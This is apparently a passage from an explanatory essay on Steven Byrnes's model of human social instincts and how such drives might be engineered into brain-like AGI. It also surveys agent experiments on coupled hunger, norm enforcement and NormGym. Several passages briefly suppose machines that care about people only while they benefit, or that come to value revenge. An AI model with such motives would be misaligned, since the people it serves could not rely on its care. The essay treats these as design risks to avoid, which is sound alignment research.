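The same method would not work for what other people see or think. A hardwired circuit has signals for pleasure, pain and arousal, but none that stands for a saxophone, so it cannot respond when the girl imagines her mother looking at one.

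Byrnes distinguishes this quick, automatic reading from ordinary empathy, which may take effort and last much longer. The quick reading can also play a part in unkind feelings, since a girl must register that her brother is happy to envy his happiness. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that ordinary empathy, including empathic distress, begins when a reading is strong and lasts long enough for the girl's feelings to start matching the other person's.

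Another commenter doubted that thinking "She's happy" is enough like being happy for one predictor to respond to both. If it were, people could make themselves happy all day by telling themselves their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that the two thoughts only need to share a concept, just as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He added that people cannot simply choose what to believe, so someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely think she is diving off Madagascar.

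This reply is reasonable, but Byrnes also had to explain why wishing that a friend were happy does not have the same effect as believing it. He said he had an explanation but did not want to discuss those details of the brain's algorithms publicly, so readers cannot check that part of his argument.

### From a reading to a reward

The steering subsystem still has to turn a sign of someone's feelings into a reward or a punishment. Byrnes describes this step with diagrams. As an illustrative simplification, we can write it as a formula:

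r = g · f · a · p

Here r is the reward, and a negative r is a punishment. The gate, g, is 1 while the social attention reflex is active and 0 otherwise. The other person's perceived feeling, p, runs from −1 for great displeasure to 1 for great pleasure. The friend-or-enemy parameter, f, runs from −1 for a hated enemy to 1 for a close friend. Physiological arousal, a, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much seems to be at stake.

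Suppose a girl has hit someone, and several people are equally displeased, with p = −0.6. With invented values for the other quantities, the formula gives:

| Who is displeased | g | f | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her parent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.43 |
| A stranger | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.036 |
| A rival | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.24 |
| Her parent, but she is not paying attention | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

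Her parent's displeasure punishes her twelve times as much as the stranger's because she regards her parent as three times as much of a friend and the encounter arouses her four times as much. Her rival's displeasure rewards her because f, the degree to which she regards someone as a friend, is negative for the rival.

Byrnes can only partly explain how the brain sets f. One influence may be whether good things happen when a person is around. A father who feeds his hungry daughter comes to seem good to her, as a warm sweater might, and this could shift her f for him towards "friend". Harlow's experiments with monkeys suggest that comfort would matter more than food. Byrnes expects that f depends on two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

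Arousal here means a jump in alertness that lasts a fraction of a second. A person may regard both her neighbour and her boss as friends but react more strongly to her boss's mood, because her boss has more power over her life. Eye contact also raises arousal. Byrnes thinks meeting someone tall does too, because a tall person might win a fight.

He used to believe that people want approval mainly from those they like or admire, but he now thinks the stakes matter more. His example is his nine-year-old, who longed to impress his parents but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. This fits both theories, since a nine-year-old probably admires his parents more than he admires a four-year-old. A better test would be whether a child wants approval from someone who has a lot of power over him but whom he doesn't admire.

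The formula is too simple in at least one way. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, whatever the other person feels. This resembles Hoffman's point that a father who shouts may frighten his daughter so much that she stops thinking about the boy she hit.

### Why one circuit could produce four kinds of reward

Byrnes argues that a wish for approval would develop even though nothing in the formula refers to it. A child notices people most strongly when they look her in the eye, call her name or talk to her. At such times the reflex may fire once a second or more, and the other person is usually thinking about her, so most of the feelings that get through the gate are about her.

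According to *Social drives 1*, a desire forms when some concept is active just before a reward and so comes to seem good in itself. If the girl's rewards usually arrive when she is thinking "Mum is pleased with me", she will come to want her mother's approval. If they often arrive when she sees her mother enjoying something else, she will come to want her mother to be happy.

Approval is easier to specify because the hardwired circuit does not have to work out whether a frown is about the child. A teacher who looks at her and frowns because of a headache would punish her too, but those frowns would be unrelated to what she does. If frowns regularly follow hitting, the learning subsystem can learn the connection.

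Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants her friends to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants her friends to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants her enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick fights with them |

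One circuit produces all four, so a child would not need a separate inborn drive for each. The groups differ in what the child learns to want.

The difference between sympathy and approval may explain why helping feels so good. When a friend stops suffering, p rises from −0.6 to 0, so Sympathy Reward alone would only return the helper to how she felt before the trouble began. People often feel better than that after helping, and Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward. But the friend may also be happier than before, which would make p positive and produce extra pleasure without any wish for approval.

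Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much. That elegance is only weak evidence for his proposal, because he says there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits. He expects to find other circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared.

### Pride, and keeping a norm without an audience

Thinking about someone can set off the social attention reflex, so a person can also get a reward just by thinking. For example, someone who puzzles over a strange remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment feels pleased, even if she is alone.

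In Byrnes's model, pride comes from imagining another person's approval. A girl who shares her toys can picture her mother's pleased face whenever she likes, though the imagined face is less rewarding than the real one. He guesses that many people turn their attention to how they look to others thousands of times a day, usually without noticing.

He reports that when someone important to him praises one of his posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it. If people rarely notice such thoughts, though, researchers cannot find out how common they are just by asking them.

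Imagined disapproval could deter a child when nobody is watching. Suppose she is alone with a toy her mother has told her not to touch. She pictures her mother's displeasure, again with p = −0.6 and f = 0.9, but the thought raises her arousal to only 0.1. The result is −0.054, an eighth of the punishment from a real frown. This may be enough to keep her from touching a toy she likes a little, but probably not one she badly wants.

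Pride could also have rewarded Freedman's boys for seeing themselves as people who keep rules, but the circuit alone does not explain why a severe threat would have prevented this.

Byrnes thinks pride shapes a person's whole self-image. When people think about what kind of person they are, they partly have to picture themselves from the outside, which brings other people's opinions to mind. Suppose a boy likes both reading in bed and walking alone. He could see himself as a reader who sometimes gets restless and goes out, or as a walker who is sometimes too lazy to put down his book. He will tend to see himself as whichever his friends admire, so their opinions affect which wish he regards as his own and tries to strengthen.

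This is close to internalising a norm, because the boy now wants to be the kind of person who keeps it. He may not have asked whether the norm is good.

A person's own tastes can influence pride too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says a child may take pride in knowing all about Disney princesses because the cool older children do. Or she may love the films herself, come to admire other people who love them, and feel proud of what she knows when she imagines how those people would see her. Byrnes says his own concern for honesty grew in a similar way out of a strong dislike of being confused.

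It can be hard to tell pride from fear of being caught, even in oneself. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, which looks like fear. But he also avoids lies that the other person would hardly mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about being honest and correct. He also notes that people can be motivated by how they would look to a cartoon character, who cannot catch them.

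Byrnes is less sure whether pride can survive without any real approval. People can go badly wrong in isolation, or when they have unchecked power over others. If a child's predictors keep learning, imagined approval might gradually lose its appeal unless she sometimes gets real approval. He argues both sides and thinks pride can last in some circumstances, but not automatically.

### How people could start enforcing a norm

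Approval Reward gives a child a reason to follow the norms of people who matter to her. Byrnes thinks it can also make her enforce those norms. If her friends like baggy jeans, she can mock a stranger in skinny jeans and enjoy imagining her friends' approval.

A commenter pointed out that approval could keep norm enforcement going but could not start it. Her friends will take the mockery as a sign that she shares their taste only if they already know that people mock what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, she would have no reason to expect approval for punishing someone. Sympathy might start enforcement when an offence hurts someone, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

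Byrnes replied that conflict can begin for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain shifts Beth towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry. Other people see many quarrels like this and learn that anger usually means someone dislikes what another person is doing.

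After that, people can use anger to show what they value. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty. If Carol gets angry with someone for lying, she can expect Doris to conclude that Carol values honesty too. Carol finds that thought rewarding, so she has a reason to enforce the norm.

The commenter found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how f changes during a quarrel. Byrnes admits he has not worked that out in detail.

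*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment and so began to spread norms. This makes it easier to imagine how the process started, since a person who frowns because something annoys her can teach others to avoid it without meaning to enforce anything. But it does not explain why people go to the trouble of punishing a stranger for something that does not affect them.

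Some experiments on children are also hard to explain with Byrnes's proposal. Five-year-olds defended even the rules of games they had invented and played alone, though no friend or idol had an opinion about those rules. The children may have been applying a general lesson about rule-breaking, or the puppet may have annoyed them as Beth annoyed Alice. Children may also have an inborn tendency to treat rules as binding, which would have to come from a different circuit.

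### How well the proposal fits

If the formula is roughly right, low arousal should weaken all four social rewards and leave hunger unchanged. Suppose a parent's displeasure raises most children's arousal to 0.8 but one girl's to only 0.2. She feels a punishment of 0.11, compared with 0.43 for most children. If her arousal is equally low when she sees a victim cry, the crying also has only a quarter of its usual effect on her. Byrnes suspects that low arousal is the root cause of at least one kind of psychopathy.

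He thinks this also explains why some psychopaths readily try to make others pity them. Most people dislike looking pitiful in front of others, but someone who hardly cares about being admired has little reason to avoid it.

The studies of callous children partly support his account. Time-out upset them less than other children, as we would expect if their arousal was low. But some callous children are anxious, which is hard to reconcile with low arousal. Low arousal should also make praise less effective, but in Hawes and Dadds's study rewards worked about as well for callous boys as for the rest. The parents in that study also used rewards other than praise, so it can't isolate the effect of praise.

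Many psychopaths also want power over other people. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes this mainly to a separate drive to be feared, which may be strong in some psychopaths. But in his sketch of that drive, arousal scales the reward as well, so low arousal ought to weaken the drive. He says he has not thought much about it.

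If one circuit underlies both kindness and the desire for praise, the proposal must also explain why some people have much more of one than the other. Byrnes answers that the traits depend on when the circuit fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will mainly learn to want approval.

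Byrnes thinks many autistic people show the opposite pattern. They may react strongly even to someone at the edge of their view, but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. They would then have fewer occasions to learn to want approval, and their compassion would be relatively stronger. He presents this as an attempted explanation, and autistic people differ greatly from one another.

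One reader told Byrnes that she felt almost no guilt or concern for others but was extremely sensitive to what they thought of her. He suggested that she might have guilt and concern without noticing them, or might have learned to avoid other people's suffering because it was too painful. Either could be true, but because the model can explain so many combinations of traits after the fact, any one of them gives it little support.

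Byrnes expects people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He has not checked this, so confirmation would count for more than if he had known the result beforehand. But he does not consider it a strong prediction, because many other things could affect the result.

Animal experiments do not settle the matter either. The behavior of the rats that freed only rats of familiar strains would fit a friend-or-enemy parameter, but Byrnes acknowledges that a simpler mechanism could explain why they helped. For example, a rat might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without reading its feelings in the way he proposes.

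Nobody has yet identified the neurons behind the social attention reflex or the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes's best guess for the reflex is the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found neurons that respond to isolation and reunion in mice. He is not confident, and in his 2026 revisions he was more open to areas further to the side.

He suggests looking for the reflex by finding the brainstem neurons that detect faces or other signs of people, then tracing where they send their signals and studying each destination. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he thinks scientists could produce within years, might speed up the search.

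Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and feels fairly good about his account of attention and of how the brain reads other people's feelings. He calls the reward circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". If the human brain turned out to work differently, programmers could still build the circuit into a machine, but they could no longer cite human children as evidence that it leads to a conscience.

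## Other ways of writing social drives, and what has been built

Researchers have already given simulated agents social drives that are much simpler than Byrnes's circuit. These agents are programs that act in a small artificial world and learn from reward. They are far too simple to have a conscience, but experiments with them can show how adding a particular drive to the reward function changes an agent's behavior.

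### Sharing a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied when one agent would feed another. They borrowed the setting from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot reach it. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low at each step. The Possessor can eat the food, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores the Partner's.

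The reward depends on a quantity called the drive, D, which is larger when an agent is further from the energy level it needs. With β as a constant, the Possessor earns:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

In some versions, D covered only the Possessor's own energy. In others, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, so D is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3, or 1.55. If the Possessor passes the food and its own energy stays high, D falls to about 0.08 and its reward is 1.47β. Without the coupling, passing the food would bring it no reward and leave it at risk of going hungry. The Possessor also has no reason to starve its Partner and then feed it again, because it loses as much when the Partner's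 energy falls as it gains when that energy recovers.

An uncoupled Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see how much energy the Partner had. A coupled Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often but indiscriminately. When a coupled Possessor could also see the Partner's energy, it passed food more selectively. Helping also depended on coupling when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents could roam a field and rescue each other after accidents.

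Animals cannot read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that varied with its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, and applied what it had learned to the Partner's. In the corridor, the pair survived for these average numbers of steps:

| What the Possessor had | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
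|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The results varied widely between runs, but coupling clearly mattered most. It helped even when the Possessor had not learned to read expressions. Perhaps a random reading still changes when the Partner eats, and that change could be enough to make feeding the Partner rewarding. If so, an agent may help its partner without understanding how the partner feels.

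The trained version resembles Byrnes's idea that a child learns to recognise other people's feelings from her own. But both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, and the program labelled which expression belonged to the Partner. A machine's low battery would not teach it what a tired person looks like, and nobody would label its thoughts about people. The Possessor also had only one partner, so it never had to decide whose hunger mattered more.

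### Wanting to be understood

Babies become very distressed when a caregiver suddenly stops responding and keeps a blank face. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), Fernando, Banarse and Osindero of Google DeepMind treat this as one sign that people have an inborn drive to understand others and to be understood by them. The researchers tested several reward functions that might produce such a drive.

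They put two agents on a circle. Each could move left, move right or stay still. An agent received a signal when it crossed the other agent, a stationary object or the other agent's "shadow", which moved with the other agent but received no signal itself. People who play this game with computer mice spend most of their time interacting with each other, although they feel only a buzz.

The agents did not do the same when they were rewarded for curiosity. Each agent had a predictor that guessed, with confidence p, whether the next step would bring a crossing. The agent earned 1 − p if the guess was right and pⁿ if it was wrong, so it earned most when a confident guess failed. The agents briefly preferred each other early in training, but their predictors were never perfect, so the agents could also find surprises beside an object that never moved.

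With three other rewards, the agents did come to prefer each other. The first was for imitation and compared the first half of an agent's last ten steps with the second. The agent received the reward when it repeated a pattern of crossings it had just felt, or felt a pattern it had just produced.

The second was for influence and impressionability. It used mutual information, I, which measures how much one event reveals about another:

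reward = increase in I(my actions, your later responses) + increase in I(your actions, my later responses)

The third reward used the same formula but delayed every action by two steps, so an agent could respond in time only by anticipating the other. All three rewards depended on a response, which a stationary object could not give.

Fernando and colleagues then set a task that earned points for only one agent. That agent got a point for every step its partner spent in the correct half of the circle. Only the agent earning points knew which half was correct, and its partner got nothing for going there. With the second reward in place, the informed agent learned to guide its partner by interacting with it. Without that reward, the partner did not cooperate. The researchers also tried removing only the reward for being influenced, while keeping the one for influencing. When there was no task,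 the agents sought each other out as much as before. In the task, however, they spent little time together, and the informed agent found it harder to guide its partner. So a pupil may need to find it rewarding to respond to a teacher, and not only to get responses.

These agents learned to deal with one particular partner, and the reward could detect only very quick responses. A machine with this drive might attend to people, but it would have no reason to be kind to them. For example, a girl whose brother cries whenever she hits him has a lot of influence over him, and this drive would reward her for that influence.

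### Learning norms from punishment

Other experiments put the social drive in the agents that enforce a norm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

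In one version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others. Any agent could then punish it. The punisher lost 20 points but gained the 35 that the offender lost, for a net gain of 15. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points and gained none, and the victim lost 35.

The taboo helped agents avoid the poison. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them learn faster and more reliably to punish offenders and obey the rules, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The extra rule gave them more practice at punishing, which they could apply to the first taboo. A later paper on the same idea, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, suggests that pointless rules about food, clothes or gestures may help human groups in a similar way.

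Köster's agents did not have to work out what was forbidden, because the program marked the offenders. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed that help. Each agent could see every punishment in the group, and trained a classifier to predict which behaviour the others would punish. An extra reward then encouraged it to join in:

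| What the agent does | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Punishes behaviour the classifier expects the group to punish | +α |
| Punishes other behaviour | −β |
| Does not punish | 0 |

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. The team tested these agents in two games. In one, berries grew faster if most of them were the same colour, but planting took time that an agent could have spent eating. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Agents with the extra reward were more likely to agree on a colour, and collected more reward even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. In the other game, they were better at agreeing on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

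Which norm the agents adopted depended partly on chance. If they happened to plant blue berries early on and punish those that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue. Some groups therefore settled on blue, even though no agent preferred it. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) discusses norms as correlated equilibria. Such a norm works like a traffic light, which each driver does best to obey as long as the others do. An agent that plants red on its own in a blue group may be punished and gain little.

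The classifiers also had to stop learning eventually. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. This may have been because agents had no reason to punish a behaviour once it disappeared, and without those punishments the classifiers stopped classing it as wrong. Freezing the classifiers prevented the collapse, but would also make it hard for a group to correct a bad norm.

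This design gives agents extra reward for punishing others, not for following the norm themselves. The agents complied because punishment froze them for a while and could take away points. Each agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned, so it could not easily hide an offence. An agent that could hide an offence would have little reason to comply, so these groups had norms that perhaps no agent had internalised.

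More recently, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as newcomers in a simulated café or shop with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who broke the rule received a red X that everyone could see. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the rule, then had to complete new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. People scored 88%, counting only the best performance on each rule.

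When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the rule. The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from watching agents behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped it only after its own move brought a penalty. Most human participants said they had relied at least partly on watching others. Extra training raised a small model's success rate from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

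Even a perfect score would not show that a model cared about the rule. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers an account in which it may not need to care. On this theory, disapproval mainly shows everyone who sees it what the group considers normal, and people have to learn even which signs express disapproval. They then tend to continue a situation in the way they have learned is appropriate, somewhat as a language model continues a text. This explains how a child can learn from seeing another child told off. But, like learning by immersion, it gives a machine no reason to reject an inappropriate plan that would work better.

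Rewarding social behaviour directly can help machines coordinate with people. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compared two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One earned rewards only for its task and coordinated poorly. The other also earned rewards for being predictable, aligning its values with the other player's and recognising who had the advantage. This second agent did about as well as a language model that followed the same principles.

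### Could care come without its own reward?

Some researchers think a machine could learn to care about others without being rewarded for it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes building machines that can be damaged and die. To survive for long, such a machine would try to keep as many future options open as possible. If other agents helped it do that, it would have a reason to protect them and their options too. It might come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

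This is a framework, and nobody has yet shown that a machine built this way would care about people. The framework also makes care depend on needing others. A small child needs her parents to survive, but a machine much more capable than people might not need them to keep its options open.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI safety, suggested another route in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). Sotala thinks that people constantly simulate one another. For example, two people about to carry a table can usually predict which end the other will take without speaking. In his view, caring about someone requires only one small addition, which is that it feels good when the simulated person gets what she wants. Sotala has no interest in dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one, because he can imagine how pleased she is.

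Sotala suspects that simulating people already brings a weak form of this motivation, since even holding a door for a stranger feels good. If he is right, making machines better at understanding people may be most of what AI developers need to do to make them kind. He acknowledges that people may find simulation easy because their brains are alike. He also warns that a machine might learn to fulfil the wishes of one person or group and ignore everyone else's.

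Byrnes objected in the comments that the small addition is the hard part. An advanced AI will also understand the phrase "not killing everyone", he said, and one could equally claim that its makers need only add something that makes it value that. For Sotala's addition to work, the AI's makers would have to identify which of its thoughts were simulations of people. The AI would also have to handle awkward cases sensibly, such as the wishes of someone who is drunk or brainwashed. Sotala replied that fulfilling preferences might be more natural for an AI to learn than a specific rule, but admitted that he did not know which reward function would produce it.

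### The argument against empathy by default

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, made a stronger claim in 2023, that empathy arises by default from the way mammals learn. His argument has four steps:

1. The brain learns to predict how rewarding each situation will be.
2. It cannot try every situation, so it judges new ones by their similarity to familiar ones.
3. It represents "I am happy" and "you are happy" in similar ways, because both involve the concept of happiness.
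4. The good feeling attached to the first thought therefore spreads to the second.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu and feta. Both are foods and they look alike, but an adult who likes tofu does not like feta by mistake. Her brain has to represent them differently to predict anything useful about them, and tasting each one then corrects what she expects from it. He says the same is true of eating tofu herself and watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. She chews, tastes the tofu and satisfies her hunger only when she eats it herself, so her brain can easily tell the two situations apart and will learn that Ahmed's meal brings her no reward.

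He accepts that some empathy might appear briefly. Suppose a baby gets 10 points of pleasure from a hug and, because the situations are similar, expects 4 points from seeing her brother hugged. If seeing him hugged never brings a reward, and her expectation drops by a tenth each time, she will expect about 0.5 points after 20 hugs. These numbers are invented, and a slower learner would keep the feeling longer, but it would still fade unless something else rewarded it or protected it from correction.

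One commenter argued that simulating another person makes one feel what that person feels. Another answered that he smiles when he imagines his opponent's dismay at losing a game, so he can simulate a feeling without sharing it. People can also stop imagining how someone feels, especially if that person has no power over them.

Readers also pointed out that people tense their stomachs when they see someone else punched. The reaction seems to persist even though the watcher is not hit. Byrnes answered that tensing unnecessarily does almost no harm, while failing to tense can lead to a serious injury, so the brain has little reason to correct the mistake. He added that far more of the brain is devoted to judging whether a thought is good or bad, which should let it make finer distinctions. This is plausible, but it means that how quickly a mistaken feeling disappears depends on the details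 of the learning system.

A third objection was that children depend on their parents, so they learn that they benefit from other people's well-being. Byrnes pointed out that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness while still depending on them. The commenter replied that being nice to people continues to benefit a person in almost any setting. That may be true for most adults, but a machine with this motive would be nice only as long as it expected to benefit.

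Yoshida and Man's experiment gives Byrnes some support, since an agent that could see its partner's hunger did not help unless that hunger affected its own reward. But it only partly tests Millidge's argument, because the agent received its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs and may never have formed a single concept of hunger covering both, through which a feeling could spread. A better test would use an agent with such a concept and check whether it kept helping after helping had repeatedly brought it no reward.

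Psychopathic adults are further evidence for Byrnes's view, because many of them understand other people without caring about them. The argument is also strongest for a brain-like AGI, which never stops learning. A system whose makers stopped its training early might keep a mistaken feeling indefinitely. Byrnes's own circuit also switches off some learning at the right moments, to protect its reading of other people's feelings. Millidge accepts that evolution has modified the empathy we start with, so the two mainly disagree about how much machinery lasting empathy needs. For a system that keeps learning, Byrnes makes the stronger case that some is needed.

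### Public calls for built-in care

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI should have "maternal instincts". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he doubted that people could keep very intelligent machines subservient. According to Fortune (2025), the only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

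Hinton described the result he wanted, but a programmer would still need to know what produces it. Harlow's motherless females showed that maternal care, at least in monkeys, does not come from instinct alone. Mothers also care most about their own children, so the machine would need some way of counting all of humanity as its child. A good mother also often overrules her baby. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but people might never catch up with such a machine.

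Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that he had been proposing something similar for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his plan to build AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within hardwired limits he calls guardrails. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals and humans.

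LeCun and Hinton agree about empathy, but LeCun also wants machines to submit to humans, which Hinton thinks will fail. LeCun's two main guardrails, submission and empathy, could also conflict, for instance if someone ordered a machine to hurt another person. A rule against running people over needs a reliable detector for people, which engineers can build and test. Giving a machine empathy, however, raises the symbol grounding problem, which LeCun's short statement does not resolve.

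Softmax, a company run by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, is trying to develop social instincts in practice. It trains groups of agents together in simulated worlds, hoping that they will learn to cooperate and to care about the groups they belong to. Even if they do, they might not care about people. Agents trained only with one another might be as selective as the rats that freed only rats of familiar strains.

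## Building the drives into a machine and arranging its upbringing

Byrnes would instead have a brain-like AGI learn about people by watching them and talking to them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists three ingredients its programmers would have to supply. The system needs concepts of human feelings that its reward function can recognise. It has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. The resulting thoughts then have to produce reward or punishment.

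### Finding the concept of disappointment

A brain-like AGI that watched people for long enough would probably form a concept of disappointment on its own, because it would help predict what they do next. But the concept would be one unlabelled pattern among a vast number, so the programmers would face the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes considers three ways to solve it.

Programmers could copy the brain's method. They would give the machine human-like emotions, and small predictors would learn which of its concepts were active when it felt each one, as *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes for people, so nobody would have to search for the concepts. But the programmers would first have to build the emotions, and nobody has a complete account of how human emotions and moods work. Byrnes thinks a full wiring map of the human brain, plus a great deal of work interpreting it, might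 provide one, but he doesn't expect such an account soon. A machine with emotions might also suffer, though Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to be conscious whatever its makers intend, so choosing another method might not remove that worry.

The programmers could instead use interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained AI system represent. The machine would watch a huge amount of video and form its own concepts, and the programmers would look for the ones that matter. For example, they might compare its internal activity when it watched people get bad news and when it watched the same people wait for a bus. Once they found a pattern that tracked disappointment, they could label it and connect it to the reward function, without the machine having to feel disappointed itself.

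Designers could also write the emotion concepts in by hand, though Byrnes suspects this makes little sense. It is easy to list the emotions, but hard to connect each one to everything that reveals it, such as a sigh, a slammed door or a father's flat "Fine." The machine would have to learn those connections anyway.

Byrnes leans towards interpretability, but he worries that a brain-like AGI will keep learning, so its concepts will go on changing after the programmers have labelled them. If they train a detector for "this person is pleased" and then freeze it, the machine may years later understand people in quite different terms, and the pattern the detector responds to may no longer mean what it used to. If they keep training the detector on new examples, the world may change until the labels no longer match what the programmers meant by them. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable. He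 points out that the same dilemma arises for human values, and if he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating.

### Making the machine notice people

A machine could know what disappointment is without ever considering whether the person in front of it is disappointed. Byrnes can think of only one plausible way to prevent this, which is to copy the brain again. Crude detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people would briefly turn the machine's attention to whoever was there. Engineers can build such detectors with ordinary machine learning, and Byrnes is sure that adequate ones for human speech already exist.

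He would also make it slightly rewarding for the machine to pay attention to people, as he thinks it is for us. Otherwise a machine that people often criticised might learn to ignore them.

The detectors help determine whom the machine can come to care about. Human detectors seem to respond to appealing animals as well as to people. Byrnes is inclined to tune the machine's detectors to people alone and let animals benefit from people's wish to treat them well. He says most people have this wish when acting on it requires no sacrifice. The machine might then treat animals no better than we do when kindness to them does require sacrifice.

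### Video and conversation

To connect these thoughts to reward, Byrnes would have the machine watch a lot of video. When it saw a boy open a present and smile, it could receive Sympathy Reward. Video cannot supply Approval Reward, because the boy is not thinking about the machine, so the machine also has to interact with live people. For example, someone might give it a problem and say "Great!" when it solves it. Byrnes rather hesitantly suggests ordinary conversation for this, because he has no other idea.

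If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, designers could adjust the machine's character by changing how much time it spends watching videos of people and how much it spends talking to them. A machine that watched people for a million hours and talked to them for a hundred should care more about whether they are happy than whether they admire it. Parents have much less control over this balance, because a child spends a large part of her day with people who are reacting to her.

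### What to leave out

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards that enemies produce, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The easy way to do this is to keep the friend-or-enemy parameter above zero. In the simplified formula for his circuit, a rival's displeasure gave a girl a reward of 0.24, because she rated him at −0.5. If her rating could never fall below 0.1, the same displeasure would give her a punishment of 0.048. She would still care less about him than about her friends, but she would no longer enjoy upsetting him.

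Byrnes thinks a machine without spite would still stand up to a bully, since sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough to make it intervene. He also sees little use in copying play, lust or the wish to be feared. From an engineering standpoint, he thinks love for humanity, which some people say an AGI must have, would not differ in interesting ways from sympathy and the wish for approval.

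A desire for status would be harder to remove. Byrnes derives it from Approval Reward, which also produces pride and norm-following, so designers could not remove it just by setting one number to zero. They would have to weaken it through the machine's experience or by balancing it against other drives.

Leaving out spite could also make it harder for a machine to recognize spite in people. If the machine copied the brain's method but had never felt spite, it would have no examples on which to train its predictor for spite. When someone spoke to it spitefully, its reward function might receive no signal, or one that wrongly indicated amusement.

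Byrnes therefore thinks the machine might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training. But a machine that had once enjoyed revenge might remember it as a good idea. Labels found through interpretability could avoid this problem, since they do not depend on what the machine has felt.

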